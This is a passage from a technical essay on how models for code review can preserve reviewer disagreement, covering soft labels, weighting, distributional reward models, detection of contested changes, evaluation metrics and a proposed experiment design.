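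The loss also never compares two reviewers who disagree about the same change, because each training example contains one diff and one comment. Reviewers conflict only indirectly, when they comment differently on similar code. Suppose half of the comments on one kind of function come from newcomers who correctly warn about a crash, and half come from a reviewer with a 50 per cent authoring share who asks for a clearer name. An unweighted model would learn to give each comment a probability of 50 per cent. With weights of 2.72 and 4.48, the probabilities become 38 and 62 per cent. If the system shows only the most likely comment, authors will always see the request for a clearer name and never the crash warning, even though the weights differ by less than a factor of two.

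A project could reduce this risk by giving full weight to any objection that a test or a later bug report has confirmed, no matter which reviewer raised it.

### Giving contested examples less weight

Instead of weighting the reviewer, a researcher can weight the example by how far its reviewers agreed:

L = −Σ a_i log q_i(y_i)

Here y_i is the majority verdict on change i, q_i(y_i) is the model's probability for that verdict, and a_i is a measure of agreement. A simple choice for a_i is the share of reviewer pairs that agree on the verdict. With five reviewers, it is 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.6 for a four-to-one split, and 0.4 for the three-to-two split over the quieter log message. A stricter version, *filtering*, sets a_i to zero when agreement is below a threshold, which removes those examples from training.

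If the model gives the quieter log a 95 per cent chance of approval, the weight reduces its loss from 0.05 to 0.02, but the loss is still lowest at 100 per cent. The weight makes the example less influential but, unlike a soft label, does not record that reviewers were divided.

This approach assumes that disagreement makes the majority label less trustworthy, so a model learns more from clear cases. Tests on language tasks have given it little support. *Beyond Black & White* (Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work by Jamison and Gurevych in which filtering and weighting brought no consistent improvement, and training only on high-agreement examples made results worse.

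The effect on code review would depend on why the reviewers split. If four of five reviewers missed a crash, a lower weight limits the damage from the wrong label, but the model also learns little from one of the most useful examples in the data. If the split was about design, the model learns least about the decisions that reviewers find hardest. The weights are also crude when few people vote. A change whose two reviewers disagree gets a weight of zero, and a change with one reviewer has no pairs to compare. Treating a single review as full agreement would give that change the greatest weight, even though only one person checked it.

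### Predicting the votes as a second task

Fornaciari and colleagues kept the single label but added a second output layer that predicts the distribution of annotators' votes. Both outputs use the same underlying network, and training minimises the sum of their losses:

L = H(y, q) + D(p, r)

The first output, q, predicts the single label y, and the second, r, predicts the vote distribution p. For D, they tried cross-entropy, the usual Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ r), and its reverse, KL(r ‖ p).

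The two directions penalise overconfidence differently. Suppose the votes on the log message are 60 per cent "approve" and 40 per cent "object", and the second output gives "approve" 99 per cent. The usual divergence is about 1.7 bits, and it grows without limit as the prediction for "approve" approaches 100 per cent. The reverse is 0.66 bits and can't exceed 0.74 when the output overestimates "approve". The usual version is therefore safer for a project that wants to avoid missing minority objections.

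The researchers tested the method on two language tasks. In one, at least five people had labelled each word in a set of tweets with its part of speech. In the other, at least four had judged whether a word stem belonged to a word. The table gives averages over ten runs, with the range across the three versions of D.

| Test | Accuracy, one task | Accuracy, two tasks | F1, one task | F1, two tasks |
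|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, cross-validation | 85.7 | 86.6–86.8 | 85.0 | 85.9–86.0 |
| Parts of speech, separate test set | 85.8 | 85.9–86.3 | 74.6 | 75.0–75.1 |
| Word stems | 73.6 | 75.3–77.1 | 57.6 | 55.6–58.4 |

The second task raised accuracy in every case, usually slightly, but two of the three versions lowered F1 on word stems. The main labels in this experiment were not the majority votes, so the second task gave the model extra information. Fornaciari and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with majority votes as the main labels. Accuracy still rose in every case, but all three versions lowered F1 on word stems.

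This method assumes that each item has a label worth predicting, and that the votes add information about how ambiguous the item is. It fits a project whose maintainers have to reach one decision but want to keep a record of dissent. The first output could predict whether a change will merge, and the second how its reviewers will vote. But Fornaciari and colleagues used the second output only to improve the first, and did not measure how well it predicted the votes.

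In Uma and colleagues' comparison across language and image tasks, soft labels alone did best when each item had many judgements by good annotators. Otherwise, combining single labels with soft ones generally gave the best accuracy. Most code changes have only a few votes, which favours the combination, but the single labels in the compared datasets were established separately from the crowd's votes. A code review dataset would need labels from a similarly separate source, such as test results.

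### Reward models and evenly split reviewers

A *reward model* scores outputs, and a second model learns to produce outputs that score higher. In *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025) trained a comment generator this way. One reward measures how close a generated comment is in meaning to the human one, and the other measures how well a model can reproduce the code author's actual edits from the comment. Both rely on a single recorded review. If the recorded reviewer wanted the log message left visible, a comment defending the quieter log would get a low reward, even if other reviewers agreed with it.

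Most reward models learn from comparisons. A person sees two outputs and picks the better one, and the *Bradley-Terry model* turns the difference between their rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If a share s of reviewers prefers A, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when this probability equals s, which requires:

r_A − r_B = log(s / (1 − s))

Let A be the quieter log and B the visible message. If ten reviewers split evenly, s is 0.5 and the difference in reward is zero. Ten reviewers who didn't care and picked at random would, on average, produce the same result. The reward model therefore can't distinguish a case where either choice would leave half the team unhappy from one where nobody would mind. With a three-to-two split, the difference is 0.41 in favour of A. A model trained to maximise this reward would be pushed to choose the quieter log every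 time, not 60 per cent of the time. If the researcher first reduces the votes to a majority label, s becomes 1, and the loss keeps pushing the rewards apart as if the reviewers had been unanimous.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) traces the problem to *hidden context*, anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the reviewer's identity or the release date behind a procedural -2. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and every pair of options compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks the options by *Borda count*, the average share of people who prefer an option to each of the others.

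This can reverse the order of two options when a third is added. Suppose the third option, C, keeps the message visible but words it badly. Three of five reviewers prefer the quiet log A to both visible versions, two prefer both visible versions to A, and everyone prefers B to C. On average, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 70 per cent, so B gets the higher reward even though most reviewers prefer A.

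Comparisons also don't record how much people care. If 80 per cent of developers slightly prefer to omit a log message and 20 per cent badly need it to diagnose failures, the model learns only that omitting it wins four times out of five. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of each option from such comparisons, however many there are.

### Rewards with a spread

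Their remedy is to predict a distribution of rewards for each output. In the simpler version, each output has a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ, and the loss for a comparison that A won is:

L = −log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so it gives the chance that a reward drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. A second, *categorical* version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced reward values.

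When a pair is evenly split, the spread has to be inferred from comparisons with other outputs, because Φ(0) is one half whatever the standard deviations are. Suppose everyone agrees that version C is slightly better than version D. A contested version might beat each of them half the time, because its supporters rank it above both and its opponents rank it below both. A version that everyone considers average would lose to C and beat D. People seldom compare several versions of one change in code review, so a model would have to learn the pattern from similar changes.

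Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on chatbot replies. Some annotators had chosen the more helpful of two replies and others the less harmful one, and the researchers hid from the model which instruction each annotator had followed. They calculated r², the share of the variation in rewards that the replies account for. In the simpler version, r² was 0.89 for a model trained only on helpfulness and 0.77 for one trained only on harmlessness, but 0.53 when the two were mixed. The drop showed that the data combined different standards, even though the model had no labels for them.

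They then scored each reply by the 1st percentile of its reward distribution instead of the mean. This cut the share of cases in which the categorical version of the reward model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one from 32 to 13 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for an ordinary reward model. The categorical version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66 per cent with either scoring method, slightly below the ordinary model's 68. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these rewards.

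For code, such scoring would work like a mild veto. A change with a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 would score about -3.7, while a change that everyone considers acceptable, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, would score just above zero. This makes sense when the objectors fear a security hole, but less so for matters of taste, where it would teach a model to avoid anything a reviewer might dislike.

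In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot replies. Preferences diverged in 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. The most common reason they found was the length and detail of the reply, which played a part in 38 and 44 per cent, respectively, of the disagreements they examined. Errors in the replies played a part in 14 and 24 per cent.

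Their reward model also predicts a mean and a spread, but it learns from how strongly annotators preferred a reply. A difference in reward of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The loss compares the predicted share of each answer with the annotators' answers, so even a single pair can show whether they disagree or don't care. The model needs a wide spread to fit the answers if half the annotators strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, but a narrow one if they all call it a tie.

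The table gives each model's accuracy in predicting which reply people preferred, and its score for recognising contested pairs. This score is the chance that the model ranks a random contested pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: contested pairs | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: contested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
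| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, new loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of 1-to-5 ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

A Bradley-Terry model trained on every vote did no better than guessing at recognising contested pairs, although in theory it should give them smaller differences in reward. The new loss did better without reducing accuracy, but a score of 0.615 means that the model still gets nearly four in ten such comparisons wrong.

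The last row is the closest to code review. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each reply separately, from 1 to 5. The model predicted the distribution of those ratings and treated a reply as divisive if both 1 and 5 were likely. A similar model could predict the distribution of Gerrit scores for a revision, although those scores also depend on reviewers' permissions.

### Separate rewards for separate criteria

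Some conflicts exist only because one score has to cover several qualities. Suppose one reviewer prefers version A of a function because it is faster, and another prefers version B because it is easier to read. A single reward model is trained on one vote for each version. But both reviewers might choose A if asked only about speed and B if asked only about readability.

What remains is a disagreement about priorities:

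r = w × r_speed + (1 − w) × r_readability

If A leads by 2 points on speed and trails by 1 on readability, a reviewer who gives speed half the weight prefers A by 0.5 points, while one who gives it a fifth prefers B by 0.4. The project can set w openly and choose a different value for a payment system than for a script that runs once a month.

In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained reward models for code that score five criteria separately. Each model receives the code with an instruction naming the criterion, and learns with a Bradley-Terry loss from more than 350,000 pairs of code versions. In about a fifth of the training examples the instruction listed all five criteria, and 15 per cent had no instruction. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model preferred the right version in tests when the instruction named the relevant criterion, when it listed all five,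 and when the model was trained without any instructions.

| Criterion | Criterion named | All five listed | Trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 91.8% | 90.9% | 90.6% |
| Speed | 83.7% | 81.1% | 80.8% |
| Memory use | 92.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Readability and maintainability | 86.1% | 82.5% | 82.1% |
| Security | 93.3% | 91.4% | 91.9% |
| Overall | 89.8% | 88.2% | 87.9% |

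Naming the criterion raised accuracy most on readability, by about 4 points, and made little difference on correctness. The criteria are not interchangeable. A model trained only on correctness scored 90.3 per cent on that criterion but 62.3 on readability and 58.8 on speed, compared with 50 for guessing.

These judgements are about code, not conflicts between reviewers. Many of the pairs come from GitHub commits, and Paul and colleagues treated the version after each commit as the better one. They also used several language models to remove commits with more than one purpose or no clear purpose. This made the training data cleaner but probably removed many changes that would have required reviewers to weigh one quality against another. The results show that a model can distinguish between five criteria. Whether two reviewers who disagree overall would agree on each criterion still needs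 testing. A project could ask such reviewers to score speed, readability and security separately on changes they had already disagreed about.

Separate criteria won't help when reviewers disagree about a single quality. Mokhova and colleagues' experts differed most over commenting, and a separate score for commenting would only record the same split. The five criteria also leave out timing and scope, which a model can't judge from the code alone.

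## Flagging contested changes and measuring whether it works

To use the predictions from any of these methods, a project needs a rule for when to warn people that a change is likely to divide its reviewers, so that somebody takes another look before it merges. Such a rule is easy to write, but finding the right changes is much harder, at least judging by the language tasks where researchers have tried it. The usual scores also don't show whether a model has succeeded.

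### From a prediction to a flag

One rule uses the entropy of the predicted verdicts:

H(q) = −[q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)]

Entropy is 1 bit when the predicted share of objections is 50 per cent, 0.92 bits when it is a third, and 0.29 bits when it is 5 per cent. The project flags every change whose entropy is above a chosen value.

If the model has a separate output for each reviewer, the project can also look at the spread between those outputs. Suppose the model gives each of four reviewers a 50 per cent chance of objecting to one change. For another change, it gives two of them 95 per cent and the other two 5 per cent. The average is 50 per cent both times, so the entropy is the same, but only the second prediction shows who is likely to be on each side. Spread alone is a poor rule, however, because the first change has no spread, yet any two of its reviewers would still disagree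 half the time.

A model can also learn to predict disagreement directly. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, tried this on three sets of texts that people had rated for offensiveness, hate or toxicity. Some of their models predicted the variance of the ratings, and others predicted the whole distribution, from which the researchers calculated the variance. Both approaches ranked the texts about equally well, with a rank correlation between predicted and actual variance of roughly 0.3 to 0.45, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

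On the toxicity data, every model had an F1 of about 0.92 for detecting whether the raters differed at all. Flagging every comment would have scored the same, because the raters differed on about 85 per cent of the comments.

Variance doesn't distinguish a real clash from a range of mild opinions, so Zhang and Çöltekin also propose an *opposition index*:

index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

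P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of ratings at the bottom, middle and top of the scale. For Gerrit scores, a project could count a -2 as low, a -1 as middle and any approval as high. Two -2 scores, one -1 and two approvals would then give an index of 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.64, while three approvals and two -1 scores would give zero. The models in the experiment underestimated the strongest conflicts, typically predicting about 0.4 when the true index was close to 1.

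### Doubt about people and doubt about the model

A prediction of 50 per cent may mean that reviewers differ about this kind of change, or that the model has seen too few changes like it. Inoshita and Ueno separate the two by sampling many versions of a model's final layer, all trained on the same data:

total doubt = H(average of the predictions)

doubt about people = average of H(each prediction)

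doubt about the model = total doubt − doubt about people

The technical names for the last two are *aleatoric* and *epistemic* uncertainty. The table applies the formulas to two versions of a model.

| Predicted chances of objecting | Total doubt | About people | About the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 bit | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 95% and 5% | 1.00 bit | 0.29 | 0.71 |

In the top row, both versions of the model predict that reviewers will split, which is a reason to flag the change. In the bottom row, the two versions make confident but opposite predictions, so the project should treat the change as unfamiliar and collect more verdicts on similar ones. If the bottom row's numbers were instead one model's outputs for two reviewers, they would mean that the model predicts those reviewers will disagree.

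In Inoshita and Ueno's test on Reddit comments, the emotions with the most doubt about people tended to be those that annotators disagreed about most. The correlation across 23 emotions was 0.49 with soft labels (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.78), compared with 0.21 to 0.29 for three standard methods. Because the test compared emotions, it doesn't show whether the method can pick out the individual comments that divide annotators. A similar model of code review might learn that interface changes divide reviewers more than bug fixes do, without learning which interface changes are contested.

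The uncertainty that a model attributes to reviewer disagreement also includes uncertainty caused by information missing from its input, such as the release date that prompted a procedural -2 vote. The model may therefore predict a split that the reviewers themselves wouldn't recognise.

### The Arabic sexism study

The most direct test of whether these methods find contested items comes from language annotation. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist, and they disagreed on 34 per cent. Carelessness probably explains few of these disagreements, because the annotators got at least 95 per cent of hidden test comments right and gave the same answer 93 per cent of the time when a comment reappeared in a later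 batch.

The researchers trained two Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, on majority labels, on soft labels, and with one head per annotator. They also prompted GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and four models built for Arabic.

The training method hardly affected overall accuracy. F1, averaged over the two classes and three dialects, was between 0.751 and 0.755 for all three methods, and none of the 16 differences from majority-label training was statistically clear. The predicted vote shares moved slightly closer to the actual ones. Bazaid and Zubiaga measured this with the *Manhattan distance*, which for two classes is twice the gap between the predicted and actual share. The distance fell from 0.508 with majority labels to 0.486 with soft labels and 0.470 with heads, but only five of the 16 separate differences were statistically clear, and one of those was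 an increase.

Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, and moved them further away on unanimous comments in six of eight. A model could get this result just by being less confident about everything. Suppose two of three annotators call one comment sexist, all three call another sexist, and a model predicts 95 per cent for both. If it lowers both predictions to 80 per cent, the distance falls from 0.57 to 0.27 on the split comment and rises from 0.10 to 0.40 on the unanimous one, even though the predictions still don't distinguish the two comments.

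*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model scores a random contested item above a random agreed one. The curve plots the share of contested items that the model finds against the share of agreed items that it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) lists this analysis among the measures that don't depend on a single threshold, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues used AUROC to score their reward models. If two contested items score 0.9 and 0.4 and three agreed ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the contested item is higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

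The table shows the AUROC for finding contested comments. The baseline is a simple classifier that uses only weighted word counts.

| Model | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan | All dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.586 | 0.592 | 0.596 | 0.600 |
| MARBERT, majority labels | 0.642 | 0.610 | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| MARBERT, soft labels | 0.642 | 0.615 | 0.608 | 0.641 |
| MARBERT, one head each | 0.622 | 0.632 | 0.608 | 0.621 |
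| AraBERT, majority labels | 0.652 | 0.580 | 0.644 | 0.615 |
| AraBERT, soft labels | 0.664 | 0.604 | 0.650 | 0.647 |
| AraBERT, one head each | 0.672 | 0.609 | 0.627 | 0.632 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked for a vote count | 0.620 | 0.537 | 0.596 | 0.601 |

The soft-label models beat the word counts by only 0.01 to 0.08. They usually did slightly better than the same models trained on majority labels, while separate heads gave no consistent gain. GPT-5.6 Terra estimated how many of the three annotators would answer yes, and the researchers averaged three runs. It clearly beat the word counts only on the Saudi comments, so uncertainty in a language model's answers isn't a reliable sign that people will disagree.

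Yes-or-no flags did no better. Only three of the 16 results from MARBERT and AraBERT had a higher F1 than flagging every comment, and all three came from soft-label models that flagged too many comments. One flagged 56 per cent of the Egyptian comments, while the annotators disagreed on 25 per cent. Bazaid and Zubiaga conclude that flagging contested content for human review "remains an open problem".

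The labels are part of the difficulty. If 20 per cent of native speakers would dissent on a comment, a panel of three will split on it 48 per cent of the time. Even a model that estimated the 20 per cent correctly could not predict which of these comments would be labelled contested. Labels based on two or three code reviewers' verdicts would have the same problem.

### What a threshold costs

Suppose 200 of a project's 1,000 changes are contested. A detector finds 60 per cent of them and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the other 800.

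| | Contested | Not contested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 160 | 280 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 640 | 720 |

Of the 280 flags, 120 (43 per cent) are right. This detector is better than any in the Arabic study. If the scores of contested and agreed changes follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUROC of 0.65 would find only 38 per cent of the contested changes at the same false-alarm rate, and 32 per cent of its flags would be right. With an AUROC of 0.60, close to that of the word counts, 28 per cent would be right, compared with 20 per cent for flags placed at random.

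The share of correct flags also depends on how common contested changes are. In QtBase, 6 per cent of all changes have split scores. If that share of changes were contested, only 16 per cent of the first detector's flags would be correct. False alarms matter because people learn to ignore the flags. Pereira and colleagues mention feedback from engineers that noisy comments from AI reviewers reduce productivity and slow adoption.

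The right threshold depends on two costs. Let c be the cost of an extra human look and m the cost of a missed conflict. If the extra look always catches the conflict, flagging a change is worthwhile when:

P(contested) > c / m

If an extra look takes 15 minutes and a missed conflict causes two hours of rework, the threshold is 12.5 per cent. Over the 1,000 changes, ignoring the problem would lead to 400 hours of rework, and checking every change would take 250 hours. Using the detector in the table would take 230 hours, 70 for extra looks and 160 for rework after missed conflicts, which is only 20 fewer than checking everything. At this setting, using the detector takes the least time of the three options only if the rework for a missed conflict takes between about 2.3 and 9 times as long as an extra look.

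P(contested) is the probability that reviewers will split, which depends on the number of reviewers as well as the predicted share who would object. If 20 per cent of reviewers would object, a group of five will split 67 per cent of the time, about twice as often as a pair. The project has to decide how many reviewers the score assumes, then check on held-out changes that reviewers split on about 30 per cent of the changes scored at 30 per cent.

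Real figures for m are scarce. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites data from Gerrit projects in which review took 0.33 days for changes with one round, 5.3 days for two to six rounds, and 31.3 days for more than six. A flag could save less time than these differences suggest, since larger changes need more rounds whether or not anyone disagrees, and most of the review time is probably spent waiting.

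### What a flag should contain

A useful flag states the concern, the opposing positions, and who can decide, because a bare warning that a change is contested gives the author nothing to act on. For the quieter log message, the flag could point to the line that lowers the log level and explain that reviewers may disagree about whether users should see the message by default. It could also link to an earlier review in which an operations engineer asked to keep such a message visible and another in which a module owner asked to hide one, and name the maintainer responsible for logging.

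Linking to real reviews is better than inventing arguments because the reader can check the links, and it avoids attributing an opinion to somebody who hasn't looked at the change. When the model is uncertain because it lacks similar examples, the flag should give that reason instead of predicting a dispute.

Who should decide depends on the concern. If two reviewers disagree about whether a release is too close, the release manager can decide. For a design dispute, the flag might suggest a short discussion before the author writes another revision.

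Explaining a predicted disagreement is harder than predicting it. Xu and Jurgens report that most methods for explaining language models address why a model gave a particular answer, not why people would differ. Researchers have seldom checked the newer explanations against annotators' behaviour. A flag could therefore include a plausible concern that no reviewer holds. A project can test for this by asking reviewers to write down their concerns before they see the flag.

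### Scores that hide disagreement

Scoring a review against one reference comment can make a good reviewer look bad. In Pereira and colleagues' benchmark, Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1 per cent of the known bugs. But the language models that served as judges rated 78 per cent of its comments useful. Counting only the known bugs would make the tool look almost worthless, and counting only useful comments would hide that it missed more than nine bugs in ten. (Human experts often disagreed about the same kind of label, so neither figure is exact.)

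Flags have the same problem. If the record contains one objection to the quieter log, a system that repeats it as the only view gets full marks, while one that correctly describes both sides gets credit for at most one of them.

Scoring models against the majority label also hides information. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 19 comments that made derogatory generalisations about women. Models had marked them as sexist, but the majority of annotators had labelled them "not sexist". One annotator had agreed with the models on 14 of them, yet all 19 counted as errors. The scores also hid differences in the kinds of errors models made. GPT-5.6 Terra and AraBERT had fairly similar F1 scores across the dialects (0.799 and 0.771), but most of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were false alarms, many of them on religious advice about modesty or neutral debate about gender roles. AraBERT and MARBERT more often missed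 sexism that contained no open insult. Similarly, two AI code reviewers could have the same accuracy while one flags harmless changes and the other misses design problems.

Some benchmarks remove conflicts before scoring begins. Zheng and colleagues built theirs from 2,269 pull requests with several rounds of review. They kept only pull requests that merged, which excludes conflicts that ended when the author gave up. A language model then labelled the defects three times, and they discarded every case where the runs differed, for example over whether a defect had been resolved. This makes the labels more reliable but probably removes many of the unclear cases that a flagging system should find. There is also no standard measure. Khan and colleagues cite a review of 112 code review studies that counted 457 different metrics.

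### Comparing predictions with several people

If the aim is to predict how a group will vote, the score should compare the whole predicted distribution with the actual votes. Cross-entropy is convenient for training but awkward for this comparison because it becomes infinite when a model assigns zero probability to a verdict that a reviewer then gives. One overconfident prediction can therefore outweigh hundreds of good ones. Xu and Jurgens also cite work by Rizzi and colleagues showing that cross-entropy may not penalise comparable errors equally. The Manhattan distance is bounded and easy to interpret. For example, a model that can only answer yes or no has a distance of at least 0.67 on every two-to-one split.

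A model can match reviewers' votes well and still be poorly calibrated against majority labels. If reviewers split three to two in favour of every change in a set, a model that gives approval a 60 per cent probability matches the votes perfectly. Measured against the majority label, it looks badly underconfident, because it is right every time but only 60 per cent confident. Inoshita and Ueno saw this conflict with their soft-label model, which matched the annotators' votes better than the three standard methods did but had a calibration error against majority labels of 0.193, compared with 0.061 for the best of them. Researchers should report both measures and state which one matters for the intended use.

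For models with an output per reviewer, the results should also include each output's accuracy on that reviewer's verdicts, with a separate figure for cases where the reviewer was outvoted. The results should report every measure separately for agreed and contested changes, because overall distance and overall accuracy do not show where a model improved.

### Allowing for people who contradict themselves

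Individual verdicts are noisy as well, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, adjust for this. They define a person's *primary label* as the answer that person would give most often if they judged the same item repeatedly without remembering their earlier answers. The first step is to estimate how often a single answer differs from the primary label. If r is the share of repeat ratings that contradict the first rating, this flip rate is:

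f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

With two classes, the share of people whose primary label is "object" is then:

s* = (s − f) / (1 − 2f)

Here s is the observed share, and the method sets any negative result to zero. In one example from the paper, six of ten people call a comment toxic. On comments with a similar split, people contradicted themselves 29.1 per cent of the time, so f is 0.176 and the adjusted split is about 65 to 35. The researchers then score a model's single answer against the adjusted labels of all the annotators, so a model that calls this comment toxic is right for 65 per cent of them.

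The adjustment can greatly lower a model's score. On a large set of online comments, a toxicity model's AUROC fell from 0.973 against majority labels to 0.726 against the adjusted labels, and its recall fell from 0.827 to 0.499. Even an ideal model that always gives the majority's answer can't satisfy people who disagree with the majority. Gordon and colleagues calculated that such a model would be 99.7 per cent accurate at choosing the meaning of a word, but only 62.6 per cent accurate at judging whether articles were credible.

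The method was tested on 2,662 cases in which one person had rated the same comment at least three times. The adjustment corrected only part of the error, bringing accuracy 27 per cent closer to the value calculated from people's most frequent answers, and AUROC 36 per cent closer.

The Arabic study shows how useful repeat ratings can be. Its annotators contradicted themselves 6.6 per cent of the time, which implies a flip rate of about 3.4 per cent per rating. If all three annotators had really agreed about every comment, flips at that rate would have produced split ratings on about 10 per cent of comments, far fewer than the 34 per cent observed. The estimate is rough because it rests on 96 repeated comments and people probably waver more on borderline ones.

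Code review records contain almost no repeat ratings, because reviewers rarely judge an unchanged revision twice. Gordon and colleagues suggest inferring the flip rate from patterns across annotators instead, but on the toxicity data this raised the ideal model's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.81, so the result depends considerably on the method. The adjustment also removes only inconsistency. If a reviewer would miss the same crash every time, their primary label is "approve", even though that is a mistake.

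### A fair experiment on code review

No published experiment appears to compare these methods on code review verdicts. A good one would need 1,000 real changes for testing, each judged by five people who can't see one another's verdicts. Twenty reviewers with long histories in the same project could each judge 250 of them, assigned at random among the people qualified to review that code. At 15 minutes per review, this would take 1,250 hours. Random assignment would let researchers tell whether a reviewer is strict or just happens to see worse code, which they can't tell from ordinary review records.

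The test needs 1,000 changes because the differences between methods are likely to be small. If 200 of them are contested, an AUROC of 0.65 has a margin of error of about ±0.045, by a standard approximation. Comparing methods on the same changes should reduce the uncertainty somewhat, but a test with 100 changes would still be almost useless.

Every reviewer should see the same revision, along with the repository, the linked issue, the test results, the project's written rules and the release date. They should give a verdict, their confidence in it, and the lines of code and concerns that led to it. At least a month later, each reviewer should judge 25 of the same changes again to provide the repeat ratings for the deconvolution.

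The reviewers should then read one another's reasons, with names removed, and either keep or change their verdicts. This would separate the disagreements that disappear from those that persist. A detector should find both kinds, but a model that learns to preserve disagreement should be judged mainly on those that persist.

All the methods should use the same underlying code model, inputs and training votes. The training data should come from the project's earlier reviews, the data for choosing settings from a later period, and the 1,000 test changes from a period after that. All revisions of a change should stay in the same period. The comparison should include majority labels, soft labels, Dawid-Skene estimates, heads or embeddings for each reviewer, a jury with its seats fixed in advance, experience weights, and a model trained to predict disagreement directly. Bazaid and Zubiaga used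 a different criterion to choose the best version of each method, so their comparison partly reflects the choice of criteria. A new experiment should use one criterion for all methods and repeat each training run several times.

The researchers should compare their methods with simple baselines, including flagging every change and predicting conflict from word counts, the size of the change, or the part of the code it touches. If the number of changed files predicts conflict as well as a model of 20 reviewers does, the project should use the number of files. Because reviewers' time is limited, the researchers should also report how many flags are correct when each method may flag only 10 per cent of changes.

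Even an accurate flag may not improve reviews. A second stage could randomly assign new changes to receive the model's flags, the same number of flags placed at random, or none. Comparing random flags with no flags would show how much of any benefit comes just from asking people to look again. The study would compare reviewers' time, the number of conflicts raised before merging, and the number of changes that the team later reverts or reopens for debate.
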